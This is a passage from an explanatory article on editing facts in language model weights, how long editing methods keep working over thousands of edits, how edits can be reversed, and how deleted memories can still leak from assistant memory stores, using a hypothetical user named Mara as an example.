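In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (2025), Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues traced the remaining decline to excessive certainty about inserted facts and growth in the edited weights. Llama 3 8B gave an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned in ordinary training, but 0.99 to facts inserted by a batch version of ROME. Over a long sequence of edits, the overall size of the edited weights roughly doubled with AlphaEdit and grew more than tenfold with MEMIT, so the edited layers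 had increasing influence relative to the rest of the model.

The researchers' own method, ENCORE, ends each edit once the new answer is the most probable one (early stopping) and penalises growth in the weights. Models edited with it kept their performance on six general language tests through 10,000 edits. After 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, MEMIT scored 49.7% on the inserted facts, while guessing between the old and new answers would give 50%. AlphaEdit scored 72.7%, and adding only early stopping raised this to 88.4%. With early stopping, it still scored only 56.5% on facts about related subjects.

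Some newer methods rescale each edit using the average and spread of the internal values from all edits so far. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that two such methods, RLEdit and UltraEdit, remained stable through 20,000 edits to Llama 3 8B but collapsed without the rescaling. Later edits also worked better when the same method had made the earlier ones. The researchers attribute this to the longer history giving better estimates for the rescaling, which keeps updates small and nearly at right angles to one another.

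Other methods have also kept working through thousands of edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) writes facts into a separate memory component of the model, *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) introduces RLSEdit, and *HiEdit* (2026) selects different layers for different facts. *UltraEdit* (2025) reports the longest sequence of edits.

| Method | Edits survived | What lasted |
|---|---|---|
| ROME, original software | About 100 to 1,000 | New edits kept succeeding until a sudden collapse |
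| MEMIT | A few hundred | General abilities |
| AlphaEdit | About 3,000 | General abilities |
| EngramEdit | 5,000 | New answers and rewordings, in tests covering all earlier edits |
| ENCORE | 10,000 | General abilities |
| RLSEdit | 10,000 | Edits, and much of the models' language, mathematics and coding ability |
| RLEdit | 20,000 | Editing performance |
| HiEdit | 20,000 | Early and recent edits, in published examples |
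| UltraEdit | 2 million | Editing performance, with no test of general ability at that length |

These numbers depend heavily on the test. *HiEdit* compared its method with others, including RLEdit and AlphaEdit, and in its examples the older methods often produced broken text or lost early edits. *EtCon* (2025) used an evaluation meant to resemble real use. Across two models and three sets of facts, the best competing method averaged between 12.5% and 40.3%, and EtCon averaged between 44.2% and 56.8%. EtCon scored only 24.2% to 33.6% on leaving other answers unchanged. *EvoEdit* (2025) tested edits written as free text instead of short facts, and MEMIT and AlphaEdit had deteriorated markedly by 500 edits.

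At ten edits a week, Mara would take about two years to reach 1,000, and the newer methods may not keep working that long on her edits. They were tested on long sequences of public facts about many subjects, and in the 2024 study no subject appeared twice. Mara's edits would be more like those in the John Smith test, where MEMIT did poorly, and some would change the same fact again.

### Undoing a change to the weights

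The simplest way to undo a weight edit is to restore a saved copy of the weights. This recovers the old model exactly but also removes every edit made since that copy was saved. A developer can save space by storing each update separately. A ROME update to Llama 3 8B can be stored as one column of 4,096 numbers and one row of 14,336, while the whole matrix has 58.7 million numbers.

Subtracting a stored update exactly undoes an edit only if nothing has changed in the meantime. The two keys from the earlier example, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), overlap by 0.8. Suppose edit A changes the output for (1, 0) by d. The software then calculates edit B, with A already in place, to set the output for (0.8, 0.6) to v. Subtracting A leaves B's output at v − 0.8d instead of v, and B's spillover remains at A's key. The subtraction would leave B's output intact if the keys did not overlap, and would shift it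 by the full d if they were identical, as MEMIT's keys for "Mara lives in" and "Mara prefers" are.

A safer method is to return to the original weights and repeat every edit except the unwanted one. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues measured 9.4 seconds per edit for AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B, or 3.4 seconds with early stopping. On similar hardware, repeating 200 edits would take about 31 minutes, or 11 with early stopping, and the developer would have to test the result again.

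The original answer may be recoverable even without a saved copy of the model. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split an edited matrix into simple components ordered by strength. A ROME edit tends to stand out among the strongest components, so they removed up to 15 of these and checked the model's next word. At the best setting, the original answer returned for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. Removing the edited answer was easier than restoring the original. In Llama 3, the edited answer remained in only 6% of cases, and in about 14% the model gave some other answer.

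Those models each contained a single edit. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 100 edits and tried to reverse 50 of them without the original weights or a list of the other edits. Their method weakens selected parts of the strongest components. They compared it with using AlphaEdit to change those 50 answers back. The table shows results for CounterFact statements in Llama 3 8B.

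| Original editing method | Reversed answers matching the original model (new method / editing back) | Kept edits unchanged (new method / editing back) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 76% / 76% | 84% / 91% |
| MEMIT | 59% / 59% | 55% / 77% |
| AlphaEdit | 50% / 51% | 57% / 79% |

On these statements, editing back reversed as many answers as the new method and disturbed fewer of the other edits. The new method did somewhat better on a second set of facts, ZsRE. There it reversed 73% of the ROME edits it targeted, compared with 61% for editing back, and preserved 87% of those it was meant to keep, compared with 86%. ROME edits were easier to reverse than MEMIT and AlphaEdit edits, probably because those two methods spread each edit over several layers. With either way of reversing edits, a developer may lose a sizeable share of the edits she wanted to keep.

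General damage to a model can also remain after an edit is reversed. In *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), a single filter that switches off selected weights reversed roughly 75% to 90% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, depending on the type of fact. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 17.8 to 44.5 after editing and fell to 25.7 with the filter, 44% above the original level.

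The same techniques are a risk to a user who edits the weights to hide something, because anyone who has the edited model may be able to recover the old answer. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) presents a way to do this with a specially trained prompt, without changing the weights. Youssef and colleagues could also read the new answer from the edited matrix, with at least 88% accuracy on familiar types of fact. All these experiments used public facts that the models had learned in ordinary training. Mara's missed payments could be recovered only if earlier training had put them into the weights.

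### What remains after a record is deleted

Restoring a line in a profile is easy, but the assistant may have acted on the edited version in the meantime. If Mara reverses Edit 3 after a month, her store may contain a newer record, such as "ready for a car loan", that the assistant based on "good with money". The software has to find that record too, and it should reconsider any advice about debt that it dropped when she deleted the missed payments.

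*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three kinds of residue that a deletion can leave. Text may remain readable, the old information may still influence decisions, or someone may be able to reconstruct it from summaries and other material. Mara's assistant, for example, might never mention the missed payments but still steer her away from every loan.

Saleh and colleagues, who recovered deleted secrets from word-for-word summaries, also tested whether a secret code could be reconstructed when it was stored only as three separate parts, along with a public rule for joining them. With a single question, they recovered the whole code in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the test set. They never recovered it from an assistant that had not received the secret. When one part was missing, no model produced the full code, but the models often still output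 the other two parts.

In these experiments, two models scored zero for recovered secrets because the scoring software was written for a different answer format. About three quarters of the models' raw replies on one test set contained the secret. A deletion test should therefore search the whole reply.

In ordinary life, the clues to a secret are more scattered. In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote 456 secrets into long invented conversations, along with messages that together imply each secret without stating it. In their checks, none of these messages revealed a secret on its own. For Mara, such messages might mention a late fee in March, a loan from her sister on rent day and an apology to her landlord. After the researchers deleted each direct statement and everything derived from it, a model given the remaining clues could still identify 85% to 99% of the secrets in a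 multiple-choice test.

A language model then chose ten more messages to delete from 20 candidates. Deleting five well-chosen messages would have been enough to remove any secret, but 39% to 76% of the secrets could still be recovered, partly because the search for candidates missed important clues. Checking the deletion by asking the assistant would have given a false sense of security. In one system, the assistant's own search led to the right answer for only 9% of the secrets after this cleanup, but the remaining messages still revealed 44%, so a better search feature could bring back secrets that seemed to be gone.

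Copies can also survive in files that the assistant never searches. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the text of a deleted memory into a history table. In a test, an attacker with all the stored files and current encryption keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion. Encrypting each record with its own key and destroying that key on deletion barely helped, because 67 secrets survived in memories derived from the deleted records.

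The paper's own system, Linera, makes the key of each derived memory depend on the keys of everything the model read while writing it. Destroying a source's key makes every memory derived from that source unreadable, including copies in backups. The attacker recovered nothing. The guarantee does not cover a secret that the user repeated in another message.

Like Ohrimenko's strict rule, this destroys harmless memories. If a memory draws on f messages and a user deletes a random share p of all messages, the memory survives with a probability of about (1 − p)^f. With p = 1%, about 4% of memories disappear when f = 4 and about 73% when f = 130. The measured losses were 3.8% when the model wrote memories from four messages at a time and 73.0% when it summarised whole sessions. The system can write new memories from the surviving messages, which takes one model call for each affected session or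 group of messages.

Being able to undo a deletion conflicts with deleting something for good, because any copy that could restore the missed payments is also a trace of them. For Edits 1 and 2, the software can keep the old values as dated history. For Edit 3, it should ask Mara whether she wants to be able to undo the deletion. If she does, it could keep an encrypted copy that the assistant can't access for 30 days, then destroy the key. If she doesn't, it should immediately delete the record and everything derived from it, and tell her that nobody can restore it.
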